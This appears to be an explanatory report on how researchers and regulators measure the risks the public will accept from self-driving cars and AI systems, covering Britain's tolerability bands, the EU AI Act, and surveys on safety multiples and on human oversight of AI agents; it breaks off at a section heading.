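# How to find out what risks the public will accept from autonomous and AI systems

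## What risk tolerance means and who needs to know it

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a person or the public is willing to bear from a system, given its benefits and safeguards. Regulators and developers need to know it when they decide how often a system may fail and who must watch it, whether the system is a self-driving car, an algorithm that decides who gets a loan, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as booking, buying or writing code) with access to its user's accounts. Engineers can estimate how many people a fleet of cars will kill per billion kilometres, or how many of an algorithm's mistakes a human reviewer would catch. They cannot work out from those estimates whether the deaths are few enough or the reviewer is worth the delay, because that depends on what risks people will accept and in return for what benefits.

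*Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", and that developers test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The article contains no figure for either and does not specify who should judge. Developers faced the same gap before the Act. *Safe Enough*, a report by the American research institute RAND, explains that Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND in the summer of 2019 how anyone could establish that automated vehicles are acceptably safe, and which ways of doing so appeal to which groups.

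### The basic terms

Definitions of risk tolerance differ mainly in whose tolerance they describe. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", and leaves organisations to set the level where no law or guideline does. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for companies that build the most capable AI models, defines it as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and says that regulators should in principle set it through democratically legitimate processes. These two levels can differ widely, because a firm may be willing to run a risk that falls on other people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues on similar grounds that industry cannot set tolerances alone.

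The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of risks from work, distinguished acceptable risk from tolerable risk in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). People who find a risk acceptable are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it to secure a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and want it reduced further where possible. For example, a user who doesn't mind when an AI agent occasionally misfiles a newsletter finds that risk acceptable. A town that allows driverless taxis because some residents cannot drive, and expects the operator to keep making the taxis safer, tolerates the risk of a crash.

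A failure rate is how often a system causes a given harm or error per unit of use, such as deaths per vehicle-kilometre for a car, wrong decisions per 100 cases for a benefits algorithm, or files wrongly deleted per 1,000 tasks for an agent. A person's risk also depends on how much they use the system. Suppose a fleet of cars kills one passenger for every 100 million kilometres that passengers travel. Someone who rides 10,000 kilometres a year has a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, while someone who rides 100 kilometres a year has a risk of 1 in a million.

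An oversight arrangement sets out who may check, approve or stop what a system does, and who answers for it. For example, an agent may need its user's approval before it makes a payment, or a remote operator may be able to halt a driverless taxi. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Any question to the public should cover oversight and failure rates together, because people may well accept more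 mistakes from an algorithm when a human can catch and undo them.

A safety threshold is the level of risk or performance at which a developer or regulator permits, restricts or halts a system. An institution chooses the threshold, which may or may not match people's risk tolerance. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare this standard with the practice of AI companies. Those companies mostly use capability thresholds, which means they take extra precautions when a model becomes able to do certain dangerous things. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a proxy for risk, because it mainly indicates that harm is possible and leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm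 is.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a made-up example of how a developer could connect a risk tolerance to a test score. The developer starts from a tolerance, say a 1% chance per year of economic damage on the scale of $500 million. Experts then model the steps by which criminals might use the AI model in a cyberattack, and work back to a test score at which the danger becomes real. A model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, would need a specified level of security to stay within the tolerance. Nobody can yet establish such links with much confidence, but in this example public opinion would enter the calculation at the start, in the choice of the 1% figure.

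### The three bands of tolerability

Britain has long put figures on judgements like these. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE responded with its 1988 document. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out a framework for industrial risks in general, which sorts them into three bands.

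| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers; above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | The activity must change or stop whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Those who create the risk must assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
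| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million, for workers and public alike | HSE usually asks for nothing more, though any reasonably practicable precaution remains a duty |

If a driverless fleet exposed each of a city's million residents to the same risk, it would kill 100 of them a year at the limit for the public and one a year at the edge of the broadly acceptable band. Between those levels, the operator must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", even if the fleet benefits the city. This means weighing the cost of each further precaution against the harm it would prevent. Regulators can give extra weight to safety by letting the operator refuse a precaution only when its cost is grossly out of proportion to that harm.

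The bands rest on different moral ideas, so they require different evidence from the public. The ceiling reflects a right not to bear more than a certain level of risk, however much others gain. To set it, a regulator needs to know what level of risk people consider unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below the ceiling, HSE mostly weighs costs against benefits, so a regulator needs to know how much money, convenience or speed people would give up for more safety.

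HSE calls the figures guidelines to interpret with common sense. It admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do far better and partly because public concern often settles the matter first. It gives the example of domestic gas, which killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, a risk in the broadly acceptable band. People still objected to how the risk arose and who bore it, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting tenants, often young people, in danger. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

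HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site would be intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded once in 5,000 years. The limit is derived from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks Parliament discussed and ministers deemed just tolerable after improvements.

HSE still relies on the framework and says the principles have not changed. Its use for AI is limited because its figures cover only deaths. A regulator of driverless cars can use them, at least as a comparison, but there is no figure for a wrongly refused loan or a leaked medical record. Ziosi and colleagues report that specialists still disagree about how to express harms to fundamental rights in terms of risk.

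### User, citizen and bystander

Surveys about autonomous systems often fail to separate three questions: whether I would use the system (the user question), whether it should be allowed (the citizen question), and what risk it may impose on people who do not use it (the bystander question). A person can favour a system on one question and object to it on another without contradiction. Someone who would never ride in a driverless taxi may still want the city to license driverless taxis for the sake of a blind neighbour, and a keen passenger may want a strict limit on the danger to children on the pavement.

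Pollsters often ask the user question. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. A figure like this helps a company estimate how many people will ride. It is of little help to a regulator deciding what to permit, since feeling uncomfortable with the cars is not the same as thinking them unsafe. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners felt uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tended to believe that the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

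Experiments also distinguish willingness to ride from willingness to accept the risk. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, described a self-driving car and a human-driven car with equal safety records. Participants accepted less risk from the self-driving car, and lower trust accounted for the difference. Their reluctance to ride in it also came from fear and dread. A company that eased those feelings might therefore attract more passengers without making the risk more acceptable to them.

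Bystanders have a stronger claim to protection than users, because they get less out of the system and cannot opt out. HSE gave the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while the benefits go to people further away. It observed that people want risks imposed on them by others to be kept very low compared with risks they choose for themselves. The table above reflects a similar idea, since the limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. Bystanders are easy to overlook with decision algorithms. The user of a benefits algorithm is the official handling the claim, and the bystander is the applicant, who never chose the system but suffers if the decision is wrong.

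Polls that ask Americans to imagine being bystanders have had mixed results. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to meet at a pedestrian crossing, while 11% chose a driverless car. But *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas, found that roughly one in four people felt comfortable whether they imagined riding alone, walking or cycling nearby, or driving alongside. People may judge those situations alike, but it seems at least as likely that their answers about comfort reflect a general attitude to the technology. To measure what risk people would impose on a pedestrian, a survey has to ask about a pedestrian and specify the risk.

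The citizen question is about what the rules should be and who should make them. Three in four Americans in the TBD National Center's survey believed communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control of an automated vehicle if something went wrong. Neither result shows what failure rate they would permit.

### What people say, what they do and what they know

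Researchers can study risk tolerance through stated preferences, which are what people say they would accept or choose, or through revealed preferences, which are what people's actual choices imply about the risks they accept. In 1969, Chauncey Starr relied on revealed preferences to argue that society has already struck a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues replied in 1978 with a survey that asked people directly.

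The risks people say they accept can differ greatly from the risks they live with. Liu and colleagues asked people in South Korea which yearly death rates from road crashes they would accept. Half would accept about 1 in 100,000 from human drivers. The country's actual rate was about 1 in 12,000, roughly eight times as high, and people kept using the roads. Liu and colleagues explain that people have to tolerate more risk than they find acceptable to get the benefits of cars, so the answers may still have been sincere. HSE draws the same distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk. Asking what people "accept" may therefore measure the lower boundary of the tolerable band, while their behaviour shows something closer to what they endure.

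People's behaviour shows which risks they accept only if they know the risks and have an alternative. Pedestrians, for example, have no alternative to the traffic. When a system is new, there may also be little behaviour to study. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), only 5% of the American adults surveyed had ridden in one.

What people know when they answer also matters. A telephone poll gives respondents no time to prepare, and many will never have thought about failure rates. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that people in workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport were more willing to accept a "careful and competent" human driver as the benchmark for automated vehicles once they understood that it meant better than average. When HSE began its work in the 1980s, it held that the people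 who bear a risk should have a part in the final judgement, and are entitled to the best technical advice before they make it. Many experts disagreed, because they thought that risk figures were too difficult for the public and that discussing them would only stir up objections.

Uninformed opinions are good evidence of how people will soon react to a system, whether by using it, complaining about it or voting to ban it, but poor evidence of what they would accept if they understood the system and its safeguards. Judgements that people reach after learning about the system and discussing it are better evidence of that. However, they are a poor guide to how the wider public will react, because only the participants hold them. Whoever chose the speakers and wrote the briefing may also have steered those judgements.

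### What each method produces

Researchers have several ways of asking people what risks they will accept, and each yields a different kind of result. A regulator may need a figure, such as a percentage, or may need to know why people object, which a transcript is more likely to show.

| Method | What participants do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Direct survey | State or rate the risks they would accept | A number, such as the yearly death rate that half of respondents accept |
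| Choice experiment | Choose repeatedly between described systems whose features vary at random | A trade-off, such as how many more errors people would accept in return for human review |
| Focus group | Talk in a small group with a moderator | Reasons, in people's own words |
| Deliberative poll | Answer a survey before and after balanced information and moderated discussion | A considered opinion, with a measure of how far it moved |
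| Citizens' assembly or jury | Learn, discuss and agree over several sessions, after selection by lot | A recommendation to whoever has to decide |
| Study of actual behaviour | Go about their lives, riding, buying or switching systems off | A record of behaviour, from which researchers infer the risks people accept |

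## Surveys that ask people how safe is safe enough

The most direct way to learn what risks people will accept is to ask them. Fischhoff and colleagues did this in 1978 for technologies already in use, and later researchers adapted the approach to self-driving cars, the subject of most of the evidence. Surveys about other AI systems rarely ask for a figure. They tend to ask how important accuracy or oversight is, which doesn't show how often people would let a system fail.

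### How many times safer?

Fischhoff and colleagues gave 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies such as smoking, surgery, driving and nuclear power. Participants judged whether the risk of each was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. If they judged it too high, they wrote how many times safer it would have to become. The instructions explained that zero risk would be ideal, but that a risk is acceptable once further safety is no longer worth its cost.

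Participants wanted the activity to be safer in half of their judgements, found the risk acceptable in 40%, and thought the activity could be riskier in 10%. These answers count against Starr's view that society had already struck roughly the right balance. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans from an online labour market (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). This time participants wanted more safety in only 26% of judgements and found the risk acceptable in 66%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the activities had become less dangerous, although the League's members may also have had stricter standards than most people.

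The researchers counted "five times safer" as 5, "acceptable" as 1 and "could be twice as risky" as one half. They took the geometric mean of the answers for each activity, which limits the influence of extreme answers. In 2013, motor vehicles scored 7.9 among participants who had just rated the risks of the 30 activities, and 4.7 among those who had just rated the benefits.

These multiples are hard to turn into a safety threshold. Participants saw no death rates, so "five times safer" meant safer than whatever risk each person imagined. Some results also look odd. In 2013 participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average they found that risk acceptable, while they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. This may be partly because the instructions linked unacceptable risks to legal restrictions, which led people who oppose gun control to avoid calling the risk from handguns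 unacceptable.

The effect of benefits also differed between studies. In 1978, people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship.

### A ladder of risks for human and self-driving cars

Liu and colleagues addressed the problem of imagined risks by showing people specific death rates. Their surveys in South Korea and China were done before robotaxis were common but remain a standard source for the claim that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) still uses them as evidence that matching human safety is not enough.

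Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. After discarding careless responses, Liu and colleagues had 549 participants in South Korea and 499 in China. Everyone read statistics on road deaths and injuries. The self-driving group also read a description of the cars and was told that they would provide all daily transport in future.

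Participants then judged eight yearly death rates, from 1 death per 1,000 people to 1 per 10 million. For each rate they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Liu and colleagues counted the last two as acceptance and calculated the share of people who accepted each rate for each of the two kinds of car.

The share fell in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the death rate rose. If *A* is the share who accept a risk and *f* is the number of deaths per person per year, the fitted lines for South Korea are:

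- Human-driven cars: *A* = −0.121 ln(*f*) − 0.891
- Self-driving cars: *A* = −0.096 ln(*f*) − 0.752

Making cars ten times safer therefore raises the share of people who accept them by about 28 percentage points for human-driven cars and about 22 for self-driving cars. Setting *A* to 0.5 and solving for *f* gives the death rate that half of people accept, which is 10 in a million for human-driven cars and 2.2 in a million for self-driving cars. To be accepted by half of people, self-driving cars would therefore have to be about 4.6 times as safe as human-driven cars. This multiple comes from comparing two groups who each judged one kind of car, and no participant stated it directly. That makes it harder for people to exaggerate the difference on purpose.

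The multiple changes with the share of people whose acceptance one requires, as these Korean results show.

| Share who accept the risk | Human-driven: deaths per million people a year | Self-driving: deaths per million people a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53 | 18 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 23 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 0.79 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 0.28 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.098 | 8.7 |

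The familiar "four to five times" therefore summarizes ratios from 3 to almost 9. In China, they ranged from 3.3 to 6.4. Choosing a ratio means deciding how many people must accept the risk, which is a political question. The strictest figures are also less certain. For 80% of Chinese participants to accept self-driving cars, for instance, the cars would have to kill fewer than 1 person in 100 million a year. Participants judged no risk lower than 1 in 10 million, so that estimate extrapolates beyond their answers.

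The ratios were more consistent between countries than the death rates behind them. Half of Chinese participants accepted about 2 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, a fifth of the rate accepted in South Korea, although China's roads were more dangerous. The World Health Organization estimated China's actual rate at 188 per million, about 90 times the accepted rate. In South Korea the actual rate was eight times the accepted one. A regulator who enforced either accepted rate as a limit would have to ban human drivers. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence of the death rate people would accept than of their wish for self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers.

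Even the ratio depends on the type of harm. For injuries, it averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, but for crashes that only damage property, it was 3.5 in both countries.

Liu and colleagues checked their result by describing a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver to 120 young Koreans, who rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.61 on a ten-point scale. An earlier group had rated a human-driven taxi at 4.62 and an equally safe self-driving taxi at 4.01. The similar ratings for the safer self-driving taxi and the human-driven one are consistent with a demand for four to five times the safety. They are weak confirmation, though, because Liu and colleagues tested no other multiple, and a taxi twice as safe might have done as well. The participants felt more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi even at five times the safety.

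Liu and colleagues then sketched three bands of tolerability for self-driving cars, similar to HSE's. Cars no safer than human drivers would be unacceptable, cars four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and the broadly acceptable band would begin at dozens or hundreds of times the safety of current traffic. They didn't intend regulators to apply the bands immediately, because holding cars back until they are four to five times as safe could lead to many avoidable deaths. They also acknowledged that their samples were unrepresentative and that people struggle with very small probabilities.

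Another weakness is that the comparison depends on what people think of human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* notes that researchers mostly study how risky people find automated cars and seldom ask how risky they find the drivers around them. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer most from drivers' mistakes, viewed automated cars more favourably than drivers did.

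### The safety people require before they ride

Another approach is to ask people to name the safety level themselves. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, did this in three surveys of 4,566 Americans in total. They ran the last one in May 2018, two months after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of respondents who said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

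In the first survey, 1,745 people imagined ordering a ride from Uber or Lyft. Half of them considered a self-driving car, and half considered a human driver whose safety record was available. They used a slider to mark the percentage of an average driver's accidents that the car or driver would have to avoid before they would accept the ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At higher safety levels, such as 75% or 90% safer, more people would accept the human driver than the equally safe car.

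Shariff and colleagues contrast the 11% with a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are 90% safer, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The survey question did not mention the lives that could be saved and asked people only about their own rides, so the 11% does not show how many would want the law to permit cars that are 10% safer.

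People seemed to demand so much safety partly because they overrate their own driving. Participants estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. The more safely people thought they drove, the safer they required a self-driving car to be. That requirement is reasonable if they judge their own driving correctly, because an excellent driver gains no safety by switching to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

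For the second survey, of 896 people, Shariff and colleagues replaced the percentage of accidents avoided with a percentile, the share of drivers the car would have to outperform. The old scale had given people no way to rate themselves below average, and many participants may have read it as a ranking anyway. But the new question mixed the two measures. It explained safety as a percentage cut in risk, with the example of a car 50% safer than the average human, which would reduce a person's lifetime chance of dying in a crash from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200. Participants then had to answer with the percentage of American drivers who must be less safe than the car. The question also began by asking about buying a self-driving car, while the answer was about riding in one.

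A percentage cut in risk is different from a percentile rank among drivers. Suppose that over 20 years, 80 out of every 100 drivers have one crash each and the other 20 have six each, for an average of two. A car that has one crash in that time is 50% safer than average, but it is safer than only 20% of drivers. If drivers were all nearly alike, a car 10% safer than average could be safer than almost all of them. A participant who moved the slider to 50 might have meant either. Converting that answer into a multiple like "twice as safe" would require data on how risk varies among drivers.

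The third survey, of 1,925 online workers, also used percentiles. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Half of the participants first read that most people overrate themselves, including at driving. This lowered their rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the level of safety they required of a human driver, but did not significantly change the level they required of a self-driving car.

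This result weakens the explanation based on overconfidence. If people demanded very safe cars mainly because they thought they were excellent drivers, thinking less highly of their own driving should have lowered the demand. The earlier correlation may have arisen partly because some people choose high numbers on any slider. Shariff and colleagues also point to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. That fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people trusted a self-driving car less than an equally safe human driver.

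Some respondents were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars than the averages suggest. In the second survey, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, while only one said they would ride with a human driver that bad.

### British answers to a different question

British respondents have been more receptive to small improvements in safety. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* (Suraci) describes two surveys from DeepSafe, a project in which the British company DG Cities studied public attitudes to automated vehicles. In December 2024, a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK considered vehicles at four levels of safety relative to a "competent and careful human driver", the government's benchmark.

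| Safety of the automated vehicle | Share willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

A majority would thus use a vehicle that was slightly safer than the benchmark, whereas only 11% of Shariff and colleagues' participants would ride in a car 10% safer than average. The different benchmarks may explain part of the gap. A competent and careful driver is better than average, so "slightly safer" could describe a much safer car in the British survey. The format may also matter. The American slider went up to a car that has no accidents, which could have made 10% look small, while "slightly safer" gives no number. The surveys also took place in different countries more than six years apart, so separating these explanations would require experiments that vary only the wording.

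About a quarter of the British sample remained unwilling even when the vehicle was much safer. For them, the obstacle may be cost, enjoyment of driving, or doubt that anyone could know how safe the vehicle was.

DG Cities' second survey, in February 2025, asked about public policy. Almost twice as many respondents supported the widespread introduction of automated vehicles if it would reduce the number of people killed or seriously injured by 10% as supported it if the number would stay the same. This suggests that a modest improvement in safety matters a good deal to people when they think about the country's roads.

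But many respondents would have misjudged what a 10% cut amounts to. In the December survey, 92% underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. A 10% cut would spare nearly 3,000 people a year, but someone with the average guess would expect it to spare about 1,100. Percentages have the same weakness as the 1978 multiples, because people apply both to a risk they have to guess.

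### Polls since robotaxis became common

Passengers can now order a driverless taxi in several American cities, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the ladder or slider surveys among people who live where these cars operate. Pollsters have mostly asked about comfort and trust. In an August 2025 YouGov poll of 1,002 American adults, 53% said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, and 78% would choose a human driver even if cost and convenience were equal. In a British YouGov poll, the figures were higher, at 59% and 85%.

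The American question concerned conditions such as the weather, so the 53% who said they would not feel comfortable "under any circumstances" may not have meant that they would refuse at every level of safety. Another 29% said they would feel comfortable only in good weather. The poll did not state a crash rate for the taxi, so it doesn't show how many of the 53% would change their minds if the taxi were ten times as safe as a human driver.

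That comparison can now be made with real data. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that over more than 220 million miles its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) cites this figure and adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. By September the company was reporting 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). A 94% reduction means one such crash for about every 17 that human drivers would have, and 95% means one for every 20.

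On serious crashes, Waymo's cars are well beyond the four-to-fivefold improvement that Liu and colleagues' participants wanted. The comparison is inexact because that demand mainly concerned deaths, which are so rare that, by a RAND estimate Shariff and colleagues cite, it would take billions of miles of driving to show a reliable difference. Still, Slotkin observes that strong safety data has not produced much public trust, and the polls support this. One explanation is that Liu and colleagues asked people to suppose that a taxi was five times as safe as a human driver, whereas in real life people have to hear about a safety record and believe it, often on the word of the company that sells the rides.

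Living near robotaxis may make people less worried about them. InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, reported on a 2026 American survey that asked women whether they were more concerned about the safety of driverless cars or the risk of harassment or assault by a human driver. In areas where Waymo operates, 56% were more concerned about driverless cars, compared with 69% elsewhere. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could the kind of people who live in the cities Waymo chose. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, most of the 1,280 residents surveyed were sceptical of the safety of such services, and only 5% had recently used one.

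### Accuracy at work and at home

AI systems that give information or carry out tasks have no equivalent of deaths per million people, and surveys have mostly measured how much people care about accuracy. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, analysed answers from 170 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to a September 2024 online survey. Participants rated how important it was that the AI tools they used gave accurate outputs, once for work and once for personal life. Accuracy was "extremely important" to 24.1% at work and 8.8% in personal life, and either "very important" or "extremely important" to 67.0% and 32.9%, respectively.

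The same people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from differences between people who use AI at work and people who use it at home. Of the participants who gave the top answer for only one setting, 29 gave it for work and 3 for personal life. Besanson and Todeschini expected this because mistakes at work can cost money or damage a reputation, while mistakes at home are often easier to undo.

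The paper describes the results as accuracy requirements, but a rating of how important accuracy is does not give an acceptable failure rate. One person might call accuracy extremely important and tolerate one wrong answer in 50, while another who calls it moderately important might abandon a tool after two mistakes in a week. The questionnaire also didn't define accuracy, so some participants may have thought of factual errors and others of clumsy wording. The analysis leaves out 130 of the 300 respondents because they did not answer both questions. The results support a difference between work and home in how important people consider accuracy, at least among these users, but they don't show how many errors people would accept in either place.

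### Permission and human backup for AI agents

Surveys about AI agents have focused on oversight. For *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, surveyed more than 1,000 people in several regions of the world about agents. About eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if this made it slower. Three quarters considered automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes very important. Among people who used AI every day at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

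The question about permission is more informative than most because it includes a drawback of oversight, which is that the AI would be slower. But "slower" could mean a few seconds or a whole day, and people who would gladly approve one bank transfer might not want to approve 40 steps in booking a holiday. Few respondents would have had much relevant experience, since hardly anyone had yet delegated financial tasks to AI. The questions about refunds and human help include no drawback, so respondents seem to have had little reason to say no.

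None of these questions included a failure rate, so they can't show whether people would drop the demand for permission if the agent made fewer mistakes. Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' ladder to find out. They could ask one group about an agent that pays bills on its own and another about an agent that waits for approval, and have both judge error rates from one wrong payment in 20 to one in 100,000. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how many more errors people accept when the agent needs their approval.

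### Who should oversee advanced AI

People also have views on who should oversee AI, though these are less settled than their wish for oversight. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed a nationally representative panel of 2,000 American adults for RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, those that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or more.

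Respondents then picked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who did choose an operator, the two kinds of partnership were the most common choices, even though most respondents had rated American leadership in AI as important. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

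Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion yet. It could equally express distrust of every institution on the list, and the survey had no separate "don't know" option to distinguish the two. Distrust is plausible given the findings of Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), who reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* They found general support for regulating AI, but only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often little more trust in governments. They also warn that results depend heavily on question wording, sample and timing.

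Sargent and colleagues asked who should manage and operate AI systems because they thought the public would find this easier to grasp than questions about governance. They read the answers as preferences about who should oversee AI, but overseeing a system is a different job from managing and operating it. Someone who wanted a company to run an AI system and a government inspector to check it had no way to say so.

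## How wording and number format change the answers

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question presents the facts, when the facts stay the same. Someone who had all the facts in mind would answer both versions alike, so a large framing effect suggests that people have no settled view of the risk. Many differences look like framing effects but arise because one version includes a fact that the other omits, or asks about something different. People can then reasonably answer differently, and the difference can show a regulator what they care about.

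### One death rate in four forms

Traffic crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to official figures in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Suppose self-driving cars replaced all human drivers, people travelled as far as before, and the rate fell to 0.95. In a country of about 340 million people, a survey could describe that rate in any of these ways:

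| Form | What respondents read about self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | They kill 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers do |
| Absolute risk | They give each resident a 1 in 10,800 chance of death a year, compared with 1 in 8,700 from human drivers |
| Deaths | They kill about 31,400 people a year |
| Lives saved | They save about 7,900 lives a year |

All four are correct, but each leaves something out. A 20% cut sounds substantial whether the original risk was large or tiny. The absolute figures show each resident's yearly risk falling by only about 2 in 100,000, so it is easy to overlook the thousands of lives saved. Respondents who read only about the 31,400 deaths can't tell whether that is an improvement unless they know the current toll, and most of DG Cities' British respondents badly underestimated their own country's. The last form omits the people the cars would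 still kill.

The choice of denominator also matters. A rate per 100 million miles is useful for comparing fleets, but few people have a feel for it, because someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need 10,000 years to drive that far. A yearly risk per person is easier to grasp, but it rises with the distance people travel even when the rate per mile stays the same.

Even so, the denominator made little difference in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a Chinese survey of 499 people. Whether the survey expressed risk per vehicle-kilometre or per head of population, people wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. This result supports the ratio more than the death rates behind it. If a format makes both kinds of car look more dangerous to the same degree, people will accept lower rates for both, and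 the ratio will not change.

### Safer than whom?

A multiple such as "five times safer" also depends on what self-driving cars are compared with. The four-to-fivefold figure from the Chinese survey compares them with the risk people would accept from human drivers, which is far below the actual risk. Security Magazine reported that, in the same survey, the risk half of respondents would accept from self-driving cars was 350 times lower than the actual risk of death on the world's roads. Both multiples are accurate, but a regulator who adopted the larger one would keep self-driving cars off the road for much longer.

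Human drivers also vary widely in how safely they drive. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* cites an estimate by Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, that drivers who are not drunk, drowsy or distracted travel perhaps 200 million miles per death. The self-driving cars in the example above travel about 105 million miles per death, which makes them 20% safer than the average driver but nearly twice as deadly as an alert and sober one. Respondents who are asked whether cars should be "safer than a human driver" have to decide for themselves which driver to imagine.

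Many respondents will imagine themselves as the human driver in the comparison. *Is safety in the eye of the beholder?*, a review of research on road behaviour, notes that people tend to overrate their own driving. "Safer than you" is therefore usually a stricter standard than "safer than average", and it differs for each respondent. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* observes that many surveys offer no standard at all. Some respondents may then compare self-driving cars with a car that never crashes.

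### Stories and statistics about a crash

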